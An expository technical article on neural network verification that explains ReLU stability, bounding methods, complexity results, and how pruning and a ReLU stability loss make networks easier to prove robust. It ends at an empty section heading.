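# Training neural networks to be easier to verify and explain

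## Why questions about a trained network are hard to answer

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights and biases. Training sets these parameters so that the function gives mostly correct outputs on a collection of examples. Training by itself guarantees nothing about other inputs, and the trained network contains no readable explanation of why two similar inputs end up in different classes. Neural network verification addresses the first problem by trying to prove mathematically that the outputs meet a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Formal explainability addresses the second by looking for a part of the input, or of the network, that provably accounts for a decision. Both tasks are computationally intractable for networks in general, in the formal sense used in complexity theory. Some researchers therefore train or design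 networks so that the proofs are easier to find.

An early test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which its developers explored replacing with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that no number of simulations can rule out a faulty output between the tested points, because the inputs vary continuously.

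### The network and the query

Most of the theory concerns feed-forward networks whose neurons apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(0, z). For an input x such a network computes, layer by layer,

z₀ = x

ẑᵢ = zᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ

zᵢ = max(0, ẑᵢ)

where Wᵢ holds the weights of layer i and bᵢ its biases. The last layer omits the ReLU and gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's decision. A ReLU is active when its input is positive, in which case the value passes through unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative, in which case the output is zero. Over any set of inputs on which no ReLU changes state, the whole network is an affine function, that is, a weighted sum plus a constant. All the difficulty comes from the number of ways in which the states can combine.

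A verification query consists of a network, an input region and a specification, and the question is whether the specification holds for every input in the region. One ACAS Xu query takes as its region all situations where the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and specifies that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. (Low scores are good in that system.)

The standard query in the research literature is local robustness. For an image x with correct label t, the region contains every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than a small number ε. The specification is that label t keeps the highest score. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, write this as minimising the score difference fₜ(x′) − fⱼ(x′) over all x′ in the region and all wrong labels j. If the minimum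 is negative, that x′ is an adversarial example, a slightly altered image that the network misclassifies. If it is positive, the network is robust around x. The proof covers only the neighbourhood of that one image, so researchers repeat the query over a whole test set.

### Bounding and splitting

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete, or exact, if it always returns either a proof or a counterexample when given enough time. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, observe that under a time limit a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of the queries. The usual measure is therefore provable accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust within the limit. A network may be robust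 at nearly every test point and still have low provable accuracy because the proofs take too long. Soundness is also hard to guarantee in practice. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and monitored the rounding error, but conceded that this does not guarantee soundness.

Verifiers start by bounding. The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, pushes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network. Split the weight matrix Wᵢ into its positive entries Wᵢ⁺ and its negative entries Wᵢ⁻. If l and u are the bounds on the outputs of the previous layer, the bounds L and U on the inputs to the ReLUs of layer i are

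Uᵢ = uᵢ₋₁Wᵢ⁺ + lᵢ₋₁Wᵢ⁻ + bᵢ

Lᵢ = lᵢ₋₁Wᵢ⁺ + uᵢ₋₁Wᵢ⁻ + bᵢ

and the ReLUs then replace any negative bound by zero. The upper bound pairs positive weights with the largest possible values and negative weights with the smallest. The result is always valid, but it can be loose, since the formulas treat every neuron as free to reach its extreme regardless of what the others do.

An example from Xiao and colleagues shows how loose the bounds from interval arithmetic can be. Their network has one input z between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons that compute z + 2 and 2 − z, and an output that adds the two. The first neuron ranges from 2 to 3 and the second from 1 to 2, so interval arithmetic puts the output between 3 and 5. The output is actually 4 for every z, since reaching 3 would require z = 0 in the first neuron and z = 1 in the second. The bounds are easy to tighten here because both neurons have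 positive lower bounds, so both ReLUs are active throughout the region. A ReLU that is active for every input in the region, or inactive for every input, is called stable, and a verifier can replace it with the identity or with zero, respectively. The verifier can then add the two formulas symbolically, which cancels z and gives exactly 4.

If the hidden neurons are instead z − 0.5 and 0.5 − z, each ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 before the ReLU and from 0 to 0.5 after it, so the interval bounds on the output are 0 and 1. The true output is the distance of z from 0.5, which never exceeds 0.5. A specification requiring an output of at most 0.6 therefore holds, but the upper bound of 1 does not prove it. Symbolic addition is unavailable because both ReLUs are unstable, meaning each is active for some z and inactive for others. A verifier that has only intervals must branch. When the first ReLU is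 active, z is between 0.5 and 1, so the second ReLU is inactive, the output is z − 0.5, and the upper bound drops to 0.5. The other case is symmetric. Splitting on the first ReLU also determines the state of the second, so these two cases are enough to prove the specification.

In practice, Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs, because the tighter bounds then fixed all the rest as active or inactive.

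### Three families of verifier

Complete verifiers differ mainly in how they compute bounds and when they split into cases. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine a logic engine, which handles either/or statements, with a linear arithmetic solver. The plain encoding makes each ReLU an either/or statement, and according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the number of calls to the linear solver may then grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Reluplex, the SMT solver of Katz and colleagues, postpones splitting. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, adjusts variables to repair the mismatch, and splits only on a ReLU that has needed repair several times (five in their experiments).

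Mixed-integer programming encodes the choice as a variable a that is either 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input x between l and u and output y, Tjeng and colleagues use the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = x, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. Only unstable ReLUs need such a variable, so Tjeng and colleagues tighten the bounds before they start the solver. They use intervals first, then slower linear programs for the ReLUs still undecided.

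If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints become a linear relaxation, which is quick to solve and still sound. On the second toy network, the relaxation caps the two neurons at z/2 and 1/2 − z/2, so the output is at most 0.5. This bound is tight enough to complete the proof without branching. However, the relaxation is still imprecise, because it permits an output of 0.5 at every z, including z = 0.5, where the true output is 0.

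Branch-and-bound verifiers explicitly follow the common pattern of computing bounds, stopping if the bounds answer the query, and otherwise splitting the problem and repeating on both halves. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex the same way, since each of its splits creates two new problems, one for each state of the ReLU. The developers of such tools compare them in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the most recent one.

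Case splitting takes up most of the running time. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, eight simple queries about the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and reached its four-hour limit on the other five. According to its logs, the five that timed out were the ones that required case splitting. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, but it took much longer on harder specifications. The query about a distant and slow aircraft took about four and a half days of computation and 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, and it timed out on four more.

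### What the hardness results state

Verification is slow partly because the problem itself is hard, not only because the software is immature. NP is the class of yes/no problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Katz and colleagues stated that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, where "yes" means that a counterexample exists. The complementary question, whether the property holds for every input, is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) spells out for narrow networks applied repeatedly. A single counterexample shows that a property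 fails, but a proof that none exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found that the original proof left open whether a counterexample can always be written down briefly, and that one component of its construction did not work as claimed. They fixed both flaws and strengthened the theorem by showing that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

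The argument translates 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which offers three alternatives. Each logical variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1 that feeds two neurons, max(0, ½ − x) and max(0, x − ½), the same pair as in the second toy network. Their sum reaches ½ only if x is exactly 0 or 1, which makes a continuous input act like a logical one. Each clause adds a neuron that outputs 0 if the clause holds and 1 if all three alternatives fail. The output layer adds up the pairs and subtracts the clause neurons' values. With n variables, the output can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. A fast exact verifier for these shallow networks would therefore be a fast solver for 3SAT. The linear relaxation cannot solve 3SAT in this way,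 because it allows a pair's sum to be ½ at every x and so does not force the inputs to be 0 or 1.

One might hope that the hard cases are exotic and that some mild restriction excludes them. Several results close off the obvious candidates:

- **Few inputs.** Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that a low input dimension does not remove the difficulty. Under a standard assumption about exponential running times, naive enumeration, whose cost has the input dimension in the exponent, is essentially the best possible method.
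- **Narrow layers.** *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for deep networks with one input and only four neurons per layer. At one neuron per layer the problem is easy.
- **Random noise on the weights.** If hard instances depended on delicate numerical coincidences, a little noise would destroy them. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that at a fixed noise level no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every perturbed network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently.
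- **Approximate answers.** Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, consider the smallest change to an input that alters the decision, measured as the sum of the changes to its features. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate it within a factor of 0.99 ln n for a network of n neurons.

Fast methods can still certify a lower bound on that smallest change. On small networks, the method developed by Weng and colleagues came within a factor of two to three of the exact values and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. But the theorem rules out a guarantee that the gap will always be modest.

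These theorems all concern the worst case. Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and the other theorems don't imply it.

### Explanations are harder still

An explanation query is used to find which features of an input account for a decision. The most clearly defined kind of explanation is the sufficient explanation. Given a classifier f and an input x, a set S of features is sufficient if f assigns the class of x to every input that agrees with x on S and differs elsewhere only within an allowed range. For an image, S is a set of pixels that fixes the label however the other pixels vary within that range. Checking whether S is sufficient is itself a verification query, over a region where the features in S are held constant and the rest vary.

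The set of all features is always sufficient but uninformative, so researchers look for small sets. A sufficient explanation is subset-minimal if no feature can be removed without making it insufficient, and cardinality-minimal if no sufficient explanation has fewer features. For example, suppose a classifier takes three yes/no features and answers yes when the first holds, or when the second and third both hold. For an input where all three hold, the first feature alone is the smallest sufficient explanation. The second and third together are also sufficient, and neither can be dropped, so this pair is subset-minimal but not cardinality-minimal.

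Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, give a greedy procedure for the subset-minimal kind, which later work on networks has widely adopted:

1. Start with S equal to the set of all features.
2. Take the features one at a time, and for each ask the verifier whether S without that feature is still sufficient.
3. If it is, remove the feature for good. If not, keep it.

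One pass is enough. A feature that could not be removed from S when S was large still cannot be removed once S has shrunk, because a smaller S leaves more inputs to cover. The pass takes one verification query per feature, or 784 queries for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, and each query is NP-hard in general. The result also depends on the order in which features are tried. In the three-feature example, a pass that starts with the first feature discards it and ends with the larger explanation.

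Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, report that finding a cardinality-minimal explanation takes, in the worst case, a number of queries exponential in the number of features. For ReLU networks with yes/no inputs, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, show that checking a proposed explanation is coNP-complete. Deciding whether an explanation with at most k features exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that are in NP given an oracle that answers NP questions instantly. The extra level comes from asking whether there is a small set of features for which every completion keeps the same class, so the search over sets would remain hard even with a perfect verifier.

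Barceló and colleagues find that a smallest sufficient explanation is easy to compute for a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer. An algorithm can rank the features by their weights and take as many from the top as the decision requires. For decision trees, which many people regard as a standard example of a transparent model, the same task is NP-complete. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on the type of model, though not always in the way intuition suggests, and some of it remains even in quite restricted networks. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability, since a provably minimal set of pixels can still mean little to the person looking at it.

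### Choosing the instance

The proof that verification belongs to NP also shows why having fewer unstable ReLUs helps. Sälzer and Lange observe that once the state of every ReLU is known, only a linear program remains, and linear programs are solvable in polynomial time. Stable ReLUs have known states from the start, so a network with k unstable ReLUs has at most 2ᵏ combinations to check, and a query about a single linear inequality takes at most 2ᵏ linear programs. (A robustness query needs such a set for each wrong label.) The total number of neurons does not appear in the exponent. Ten unstable ReLUs give at most 1,024 programs, and thirty give at most about a billion. Xiao and colleagues note that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 require branching, will likely be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all require branching.

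Verifiers usually explore far fewer than the maximum of 2ᵏ cases, because each split tightens other bounds. The value of k depends on the region and the bounds as well as the network. It grows with the region, and it also grows when the bounds are loose, since a verifier must treat a ReLU as unstable whenever its bounds straddle zero, even if the true values never do. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of the bounds by running the same verification problem with two sets of them. They used a classifier of handwritten digits that had been trained for provable robustness, and allowed changes of at most 0.1 per pixel. With bounds computed for that small neighbourhood, the solver explored an average of about two nodes of its search tree per image, and a median of zero. With bounds computed over all valid images, the average rose to about 650 nodes, and the time per image rose from 3.5 seconds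 to 58.

Tjeng and colleagues also handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, while each ACAS Xu network has 300. Part of this difference comes from the specifications rather than the solvers. A small neighbourhood of one image leaves most ReLUs stable, while the ACAS Xu specifications span wide ranges of distance and speed.

Worst-case theorems cover all networks, including ones built from 3SAT formulas, which nobody deploys. The developer of a real network chooses its architecture, training objective and penalties, and thereby determines which instance the verifier has to solve. Training and verification are usually separate steps, and the verifier has to handle whatever network training produces. Xiao and colleagues propose co-design, in which ease of verification becomes one of the aims of training, for instance through a penalty on unstable ReLUs. Easier verification also makes explanations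 faster to compute, since the greedy search makes one verification query per feature. Soltanalian's theorem indicates that undirected changes to the weights are not a general solution, so training has to aim for a property that verifiers can exploit.

There is a limit to how many unstable ReLUs training can usefully remove. A network with no unstable ReLUs over a region is affine there, and an affine function may be too simple for the task. Xiao and colleagues saw signs of this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where their networks fell somewhat short of the best certified results of the time. They suggest that a robust classifier for such images may need more unstable ReLUs than one for handwritten digits.

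## Removing weights so that the solver has less to do

The number of unstable ReLUs limits how many linear programs a verifier may have to solve for one query, and the weights determine how big each program is. In the mixed-integer encoding, each neuron's weighted sum becomes an equation, and a weight of zero removes one term from it. A layer that connects 784 pixels to 100 neurons has 78,400 terms, of which 15,680 remain if four fifths of the weights are zero. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero drops out of the program. The solver works on some version of these equations at every node of its search tree, and often beforehand to tighten the bounds, so each missing term saves work many times in a single query.

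Zeros also narrow the bounds. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, write interval bound propagation in terms of midpoints and radii. If the output of neuron j can vary by rⱼ in either direction, the interval for a neuron in the next layer has width

2 Σⱼ |wⱼ| rⱼ

so deleting ("pruning") the weight wⱼ takes 2|wⱼ|rⱼ off the width. A narrower interval is less likely to straddle zero, but deletion moves the midpoint as well. Take a neuron that computes 3x + y − 1.5, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.9 and 1.1. Its input lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so the ReLU is stable. Without y the interval shrinks to −0.3 to 0.3, and the ReLU becomes unstable. Pruning therefore tends to help with stability but does not guarantee it.

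### Three ways to get zeros

L1 regularisation adds λ Σ|w| to the training loss, where λ is a small constant. This penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size, whereas the pull from the more common penalty on squared weights weakens as the weight shrinks. Weights that contribute little to accuracy therefore end up at or very near zero. For MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, Xiao and colleagues used λ = 0.00002, the largest value that did not reduce test accuracy.

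After training, small-weight pruning sets every weight whose magnitude is below a cut-off to zero. Xiao and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.001. Prune-and-retrain deletes a share of the smallest weights, trains the remaining ones to recover the lost accuracy, and repeats until the network reaches a target sparsity.

Adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst altered images an attack can find, encourages sparse weights even without an explicit sparsity penalty. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε does the most damage by moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the output by ε Σ|w|. For example, with weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 0.1. To limit the damage, training has to keep Σ|w| small, which L1 regularisation does explicitly. The argument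 is only suggestive for networks with ReLUs, but Xiao and colleagues did observe many sparse layers after adversarial training.

### What each step gained on MNIST

That implicit pressure was far too weak to make verification practical. Xiao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, added the two sparsity steps one at a time, and ran Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier on each resulting network. The build time in the table includes the time taken to compute the bounds.

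| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Provable accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Build time | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 651 s | 2,970 s |
| With L1 regularisation | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% | 505 | 79 s | 22 s |
| With L1 and small-weight pruning | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% | 503 | 19 s | 11.7 s |

(The last three columns are averages per image.)

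All three networks withstood a strong attack on about 95% of the test images, so the sparse ones were hardly more robust in practice. Almost all of the gain was in what the verifier could prove, and test accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points.

The first row is not strictly comparable with the others. Xiao and colleagues gave the verifier an hour per image for the first network, which is dense, and checked only 100 images because the full test set would have taken too long. For the other two networks, they set a limit of 120 seconds and checked all 10,000 images. Queries that time out count towards the average at the full limit, so the 77 images that timed out in the first row account for about 2,770 seconds of its 2,970-second average. Under the shorter limit, that average could not have exceeded 120 seconds, so the apparent 135-fold speed-up from L1 regularisation depends heavily on the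 choice of limit. The longer limit favours the dense network on provable accuracy, but it still reached only 19% with thirty times as long per image.

The first step, L1 regularisation, also cut the number of unstable ReLUs to a third, so smaller linear programs cannot explain all of the gain. The second step, small-weight pruning, isolates the effect of zeros much better because it left the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged. With the same limit and the same images, the build time fell by three quarters, the solve time nearly halved, and provable accuracy rose by seven points.

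### Safe and unsafe states of a power grid

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, tried prune-and-retrain on networks that classify the state of a power grid as safe or unsafe. A state is safe if the grid would stay within its limits after any one line on a given list failed. Verification finds how far generation and load can move from a given point before the network's classification changes. An operator could then rely on one classification for all conditions within that distance.

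For a test grid with nine nodes, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis trained a network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons and then removed 80% of its weights. Test accuracy fell from 98.3% to 97.8%. The average solve time for a few sample points fell from 5.5 seconds to 0.3, and on a harder query, about the region around zero load and generation, the solver was 150 to 500 times faster. For a grid with 162 nodes and a network with four layers of 100 neurons, the solver found no answer for the dense network in 50 minutes but took about 22 seconds for the sparse one. The dense network scored 99.3% on the test set. They report 99.7% for the sparse one, although their count of 17 errors in 3,000 test cases works out at 99.4%.

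These speed-ups come from one pair of networks per grid and vary widely from query to query. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis attribute them to fewer binary variables. But deleting weights removes a binary variable only when it leaves a ReLU stable or disconnected, so smaller linear programs probably contributed too.

The harder query also shows that proving how a network classifies inputs does not prove that the classification is right. Around zero load and generation, the truly safe region extends over 31.7% of the input range, but the sparse network provably classifies inputs as "safe" up to 32.7%. The proof is correct, but it covers some unsafe inputs that the network wrongly classifies as safe.

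### Which weights to remove

Deleting the smallest weights does not always make a network easier to verify. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of pruning on fully connected image classifiers, using three verifiers. Without pruning, the complete verifiers could not verify most networks with about 50,000 connections and 896 neurons within ten minutes. Removing whole neurons helped every tool, and with some settings the tools could verify all the networks in the study. Removing individual weights helped only in small networks, and only when about 90% of the weights were removed.

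The encoding suggests that this is because deleting a neuron removes the choice between active and inactive, while deleting half its connections leaves that choice in place. In the MNIST experiment, L1 regularisation had already removed two thirds of the unstable ReLUs before small-weight pruning began. When most ReLUs are still unstable, branching takes up most of the running time, so shorter equations make little difference.

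Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, report a similar failure. They took nine published networks from which other researchers had pruned between 10% and 90% of the weights by size, and found that none was easier to verify than the original, although all had kept their accuracy. Their own method chooses the zeros by optimisation after training. It goes through the network one layer at a time and looks for new weights with the smallest sum of absolute values, subject to three conditions on a set of validation images:

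- every ReLU in that layer and the later ones stays in the state it had, active or inactive;
- the layer's outputs stay within a chosen distance of their old values;
- the network still gives every image its correct label.

Ideally the method would minimise the number of non-zero weights, but that is hard to optimise, so the sum of absolute values is the usual substitute. Fixing the ReLU states makes the network's output for each validation image linear in the new weights, so the task for each layer is a linear program.

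On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, an incomplete verifier proved 3.5% of the test images robust for a network with two layers of 100 neurons before sparsification, and 70% after. For a network with eight layers of 200 neurons and changes of up to 0.01, the share rose from 22.5% to 80%. With changes of up to 0.07, the share stayed at zero for most of the larger networks.

Results from an incomplete verifier don't show whether a network has become more robust or only easier to bound. Baninajjar and colleagues therefore ran a complete verifier on the original and sparse versions of their smallest network, with one query for each of the nine wrong labels on each of 200 images. The verifier proved 41 of the 1,800 queries for the original network and 1,237 for the sparse one. In 269 cases, it found a counterexample for the original and proved that the sparse network had none. Some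 of the gain was therefore real robustness, but how much is unclear because 954 queries on the original network timed out.

The conditions hold only for the validation images, so they don't guarantee accuracy on other inputs. Average accuracy at detecting epileptic seizures from recordings of brain activity fell from 85.7% to 82.5%. Accuracy for a large MNIST network dropped to about 80% when Baninajjar and colleagues allowed the layer outputs to change by 30%. They attribute this drop to a validation set too small for the network, and report that a larger one improves accuracy.

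Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, object that this kind of post-processing takes a lot of computation and may not scale to large networks. They describe it as mixed-integer programming, but Baninajjar and colleagues solve linear programs, which are easier. The objection is still reasonable. Sparsifying the MNIST networks took between 40 and 618 seconds on a laptop, but the largest of them had only 1,600 hidden neurons. Each linear program has a variable for every weight in the layer and a set of constraints for every validation image. A larger network has more weights and needs more images to protect its accuracy, so its linear programs have more variables and more constraints.

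### When pruning costs accuracy

Pruning reduces accuracy more on colour photographs than on handwritten digits. Li and colleagues pruned a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 in rounds, resetting the remaining weights to their initial values and retraining after each round. They allowed each colour value to change by up to 2/255 and gave the verifier 300 seconds per image. After adversarial training, the unpruned network classified 82.4% of the images correctly and 68.6% correctly under attack, and the verifier proved that 1.5% would be classified correctly under any allowed change. With 3% of the weights left in the convolutional layers, these figures were 62.2%, 55.4% and 23.5%.

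The pruned network therefore classifies fewer images correctly under attack, because it is less accurate to begin with. It withstood attack on 89% of the images it classified correctly beforehand, compared with 83% for the dense network. Li and colleagues found that the share of unstable ReLUs generally falls as sparsity rises, and they see the loss of accuracy as a trade-off for that stability.

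The trade-off disappeared when Li and colleagues used certified training, which minimises a verifier's bound on the loss. With 13% of the weights left, ordinary accuracy rose from 54.1% to 61.0% and provable accuracy from 43.0% to 50.1%. At the larger perturbation of 8/255, however, the same pruning method raised provable accuracy only from 29.3% to 29.8% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point. A variant that added a penalty on unstable ReLUs reduced provable accuracy to 28.0%. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers verified every sparsity level on the same 200 images and reported the best result.

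*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) studies control policies, which are networks that choose actions from observations. It proves that deleting some of a policy's weights, while leaving the rest unchanged, never worsens a bound on the harm that disturbed observations can do. The bound depends on how fast the network's output can change with its input, so a policy with all its weights deleted would have a perfect bound because it would ignore its observations. A second theorem therefore adds a separate term for the performance lost through pruning.

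### Pruning a copy

Sometimes the network is already in use and can't be changed. In *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) prune a copy and use a solver to search the copy for adversarial examples. They run each candidate through the original network, which takes almost no time, and stop if the original misclassifies it too. On 160 problems with images of digits and clothing, deleting the smallest individual weights worked best. The copies worked better without retraining, even though they were less accurate, possibly because retraining moves the remaining weights further from their original values. An unsuccessful search proves nothing about the original network.

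To transfer a proof from the pruned network to the original, we need a limit on how much their outputs can differ. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives the condition. Suppose no score differs by more than τ between the two networks anywhere in the region. Then the correct class's score is at most τ lower in the original, and the best wrong score is at most τ higher. So if the verifier proves that the pruned network's margin exceeds 2τ throughout the region, the original is also robust there.

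τ is hard to find because it has to hold for every input in the region, and computing it exactly is another verification problem on two networks at once. *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (2025) gives a bound for controllers that takes less computation. For each layer, it multiplies the size of the deleted weights by a constant that depends on the unpruned weights, the biases and the size of the input. The sum over all layers bounds the change in output, and could serve as τ. Heavier pruning makes the copy easier to verify, but it also increases τ and therefore the margin that the verifier has to prove, which makes the proof harder to transfer.

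## Training ReLUs to stay on or off

Pruning weights stabilises some ReLUs as a side effect. A training objective can also encourage stability directly by penalising ReLUs whose bounds lie on both sides of zero. Xiao and colleagues added such a penalty, the ReLU stability loss, when training their sparse networks, and later methods have used it as the baseline.

### From a sign test to a loss

Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds on a ReLU's input over the region around a training image. The product sign(u)·sign(l) is 1 for a stable ReLU and −1 for an unstable one, so a larger sum of these products means more stable ReLUs. Gradient-based training cannot maximise this sum directly, because each product changes only when a bound crosses zero. A small change to a weight almost always leaves the product the same, so the gradient is zero and training cannot use it to adjust the weight.

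Xiao and colleagues replace the test with a smooth function,

F(u, l) = −tanh(1 + u·l)

and add the sum of F over all ReLUs, multiplied by a small constant, to the training loss. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Since u·l is positive when the signs agree and negative when they differ, F is close to −1 for a clearly stable ReLU and close to 1 for a badly unstable one. Its slope with respect to the lower bound is −u(1 − F²), and the size of that slope determines how hard training pulls on the bound.

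| Bounds (l, u) | u·l | F | Pull on the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.25 | −0.64 | 0.30 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | −0.995 | 0.02 |
| (−2, 2) | −4 | 0.995 | 0.02 |

The ReLU with bounds (−0.5, 0.5) is unstable even though F is well below zero, because the border between stable and unstable lies at F = −tanh(1), or about −0.76. The extra 1 in the formula keeps the slope steep on the unstable side of this border. Training raises this ReLU's lower bound and lowers its upper bound by the same amount, which narrows the interval. With bounds of −0.2 and 0.8, training pushes the lower bound up four times as strongly as it pushes the upper bound down, so the interval also shifts upwards, towards the nearer stable state.

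For the bounds (1, 2), the gradient is small because the ReLU is already stable. It is just as small for (−2, 2), because tanh is also flat at the other end. The loss therefore acts mostly on ReLUs that are already fairly close to stable and has little effect on those furthest from stable.

### Where the bounds come from

Exact verifiers tighten bounds with linear programs, which would be slow to repeat at every training step, so Xiao and colleagues use interval bound propagation. It needs only matrix multiplications, so gradients can flow back through the bounds to the weights. They also use a tighter version that cancels terms symbolically across ReLUs known to be active, as in the example with z + 2 and 2 − z. This version takes much more memory, so on CIFAR-10 they had to reduce the number of images per training step from 128 to 16, and for their larger networks they used only plain intervals.

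Both versions overestimate instability, especially in deeper layers. In the third layer of one MNIST network, the exact verifier found an average of 32 unstable ReLUs per image, the tighter intervals gave 43, and plain intervals gave 70. Intervals always contain the true range, so the penalty applies to every unstable ReLU, and the interval count is an upper limit on the verifier's count. But the penalty also applies to some stable ReLUs, which constrains the network for no benefit.

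For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, plain intervals worked almost as well as the tighter ones. At 0.2, networks trained with plain intervals ended up with 217 unstable ReLUs, compared with 198 for networks trained without the stability loss. At 0.3, the counts were 179 and 161. In both cases, the networks trained with plain intervals also had about one point lower provable accuracy.

### How much faster verification became

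Before adding the loss, Xiao and colleagues applied a simpler step called ReLU pruning. They replaced a ReLU with zero if it was active on fewer than 10% of the training images, and with the identity if it was inactive on fewer than 10%. This changed the network's behaviour only on images where a replaced ReLU had been in its rarer state. On the sparse MNIST network from the previous section, pruning cut the number of unstable ReLUs from 503 to 278 and the solve time from 11.7 to 6.4 seconds, and raised provable accuracy from 89.1% to 91.6%.

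The resulting network is the control in the first row of the next table. Each cell gives the value without the stability loss and then with it. The last column gives the share of images for which neither an attack nor the verifier found a counterexample, which is an upper bound on the share that are robust.

| Data and allowed change | Unstable ReLUs | Solve time | Provable accuracy | Upper limit |
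|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 6.4 → 0.5 s | 91.6 → 94.3% | 94.5 → 94.4% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 9.4 → 1.1 s | 86.5 → 89.8% | 90.7 → 90.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.8 → 2.8 s | 78.0 → 80.7% | 83.8 → 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.8 → 13.5 s | 45.5 → 45.9% | 50.2 → 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.9 → 22.3 s | 7.1 → 20.3% | 31.3 → 22.7% |

On MNIST, solving became 4 to 13 times faster at settings that lowered test accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it became 1.6 to 3.7 times faster. With a heavier penalty on MNIST, the network had only 16% as many unstable ReLUs as one trained without the loss, and the verifier was 65 times faster, but test accuracy fell by one percentage point.

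These figures exclude build time. When it is included, the total time per image falls by a factor of 1.3 to 3. On MNIST at 0.1, for instance, it drops from 16 seconds to 5.5, most of which is build time.

The stability loss raised provable accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 7.09% to 20.27%, mainly because the verifier timed out less often. It reached its 120-second limit on about 26% of the test images without the loss and about 2.5% with it. The network's accuracy under attack fell from 31% to 27%, so the network itself did not become more robust.

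### Moving biases and deleting neurons

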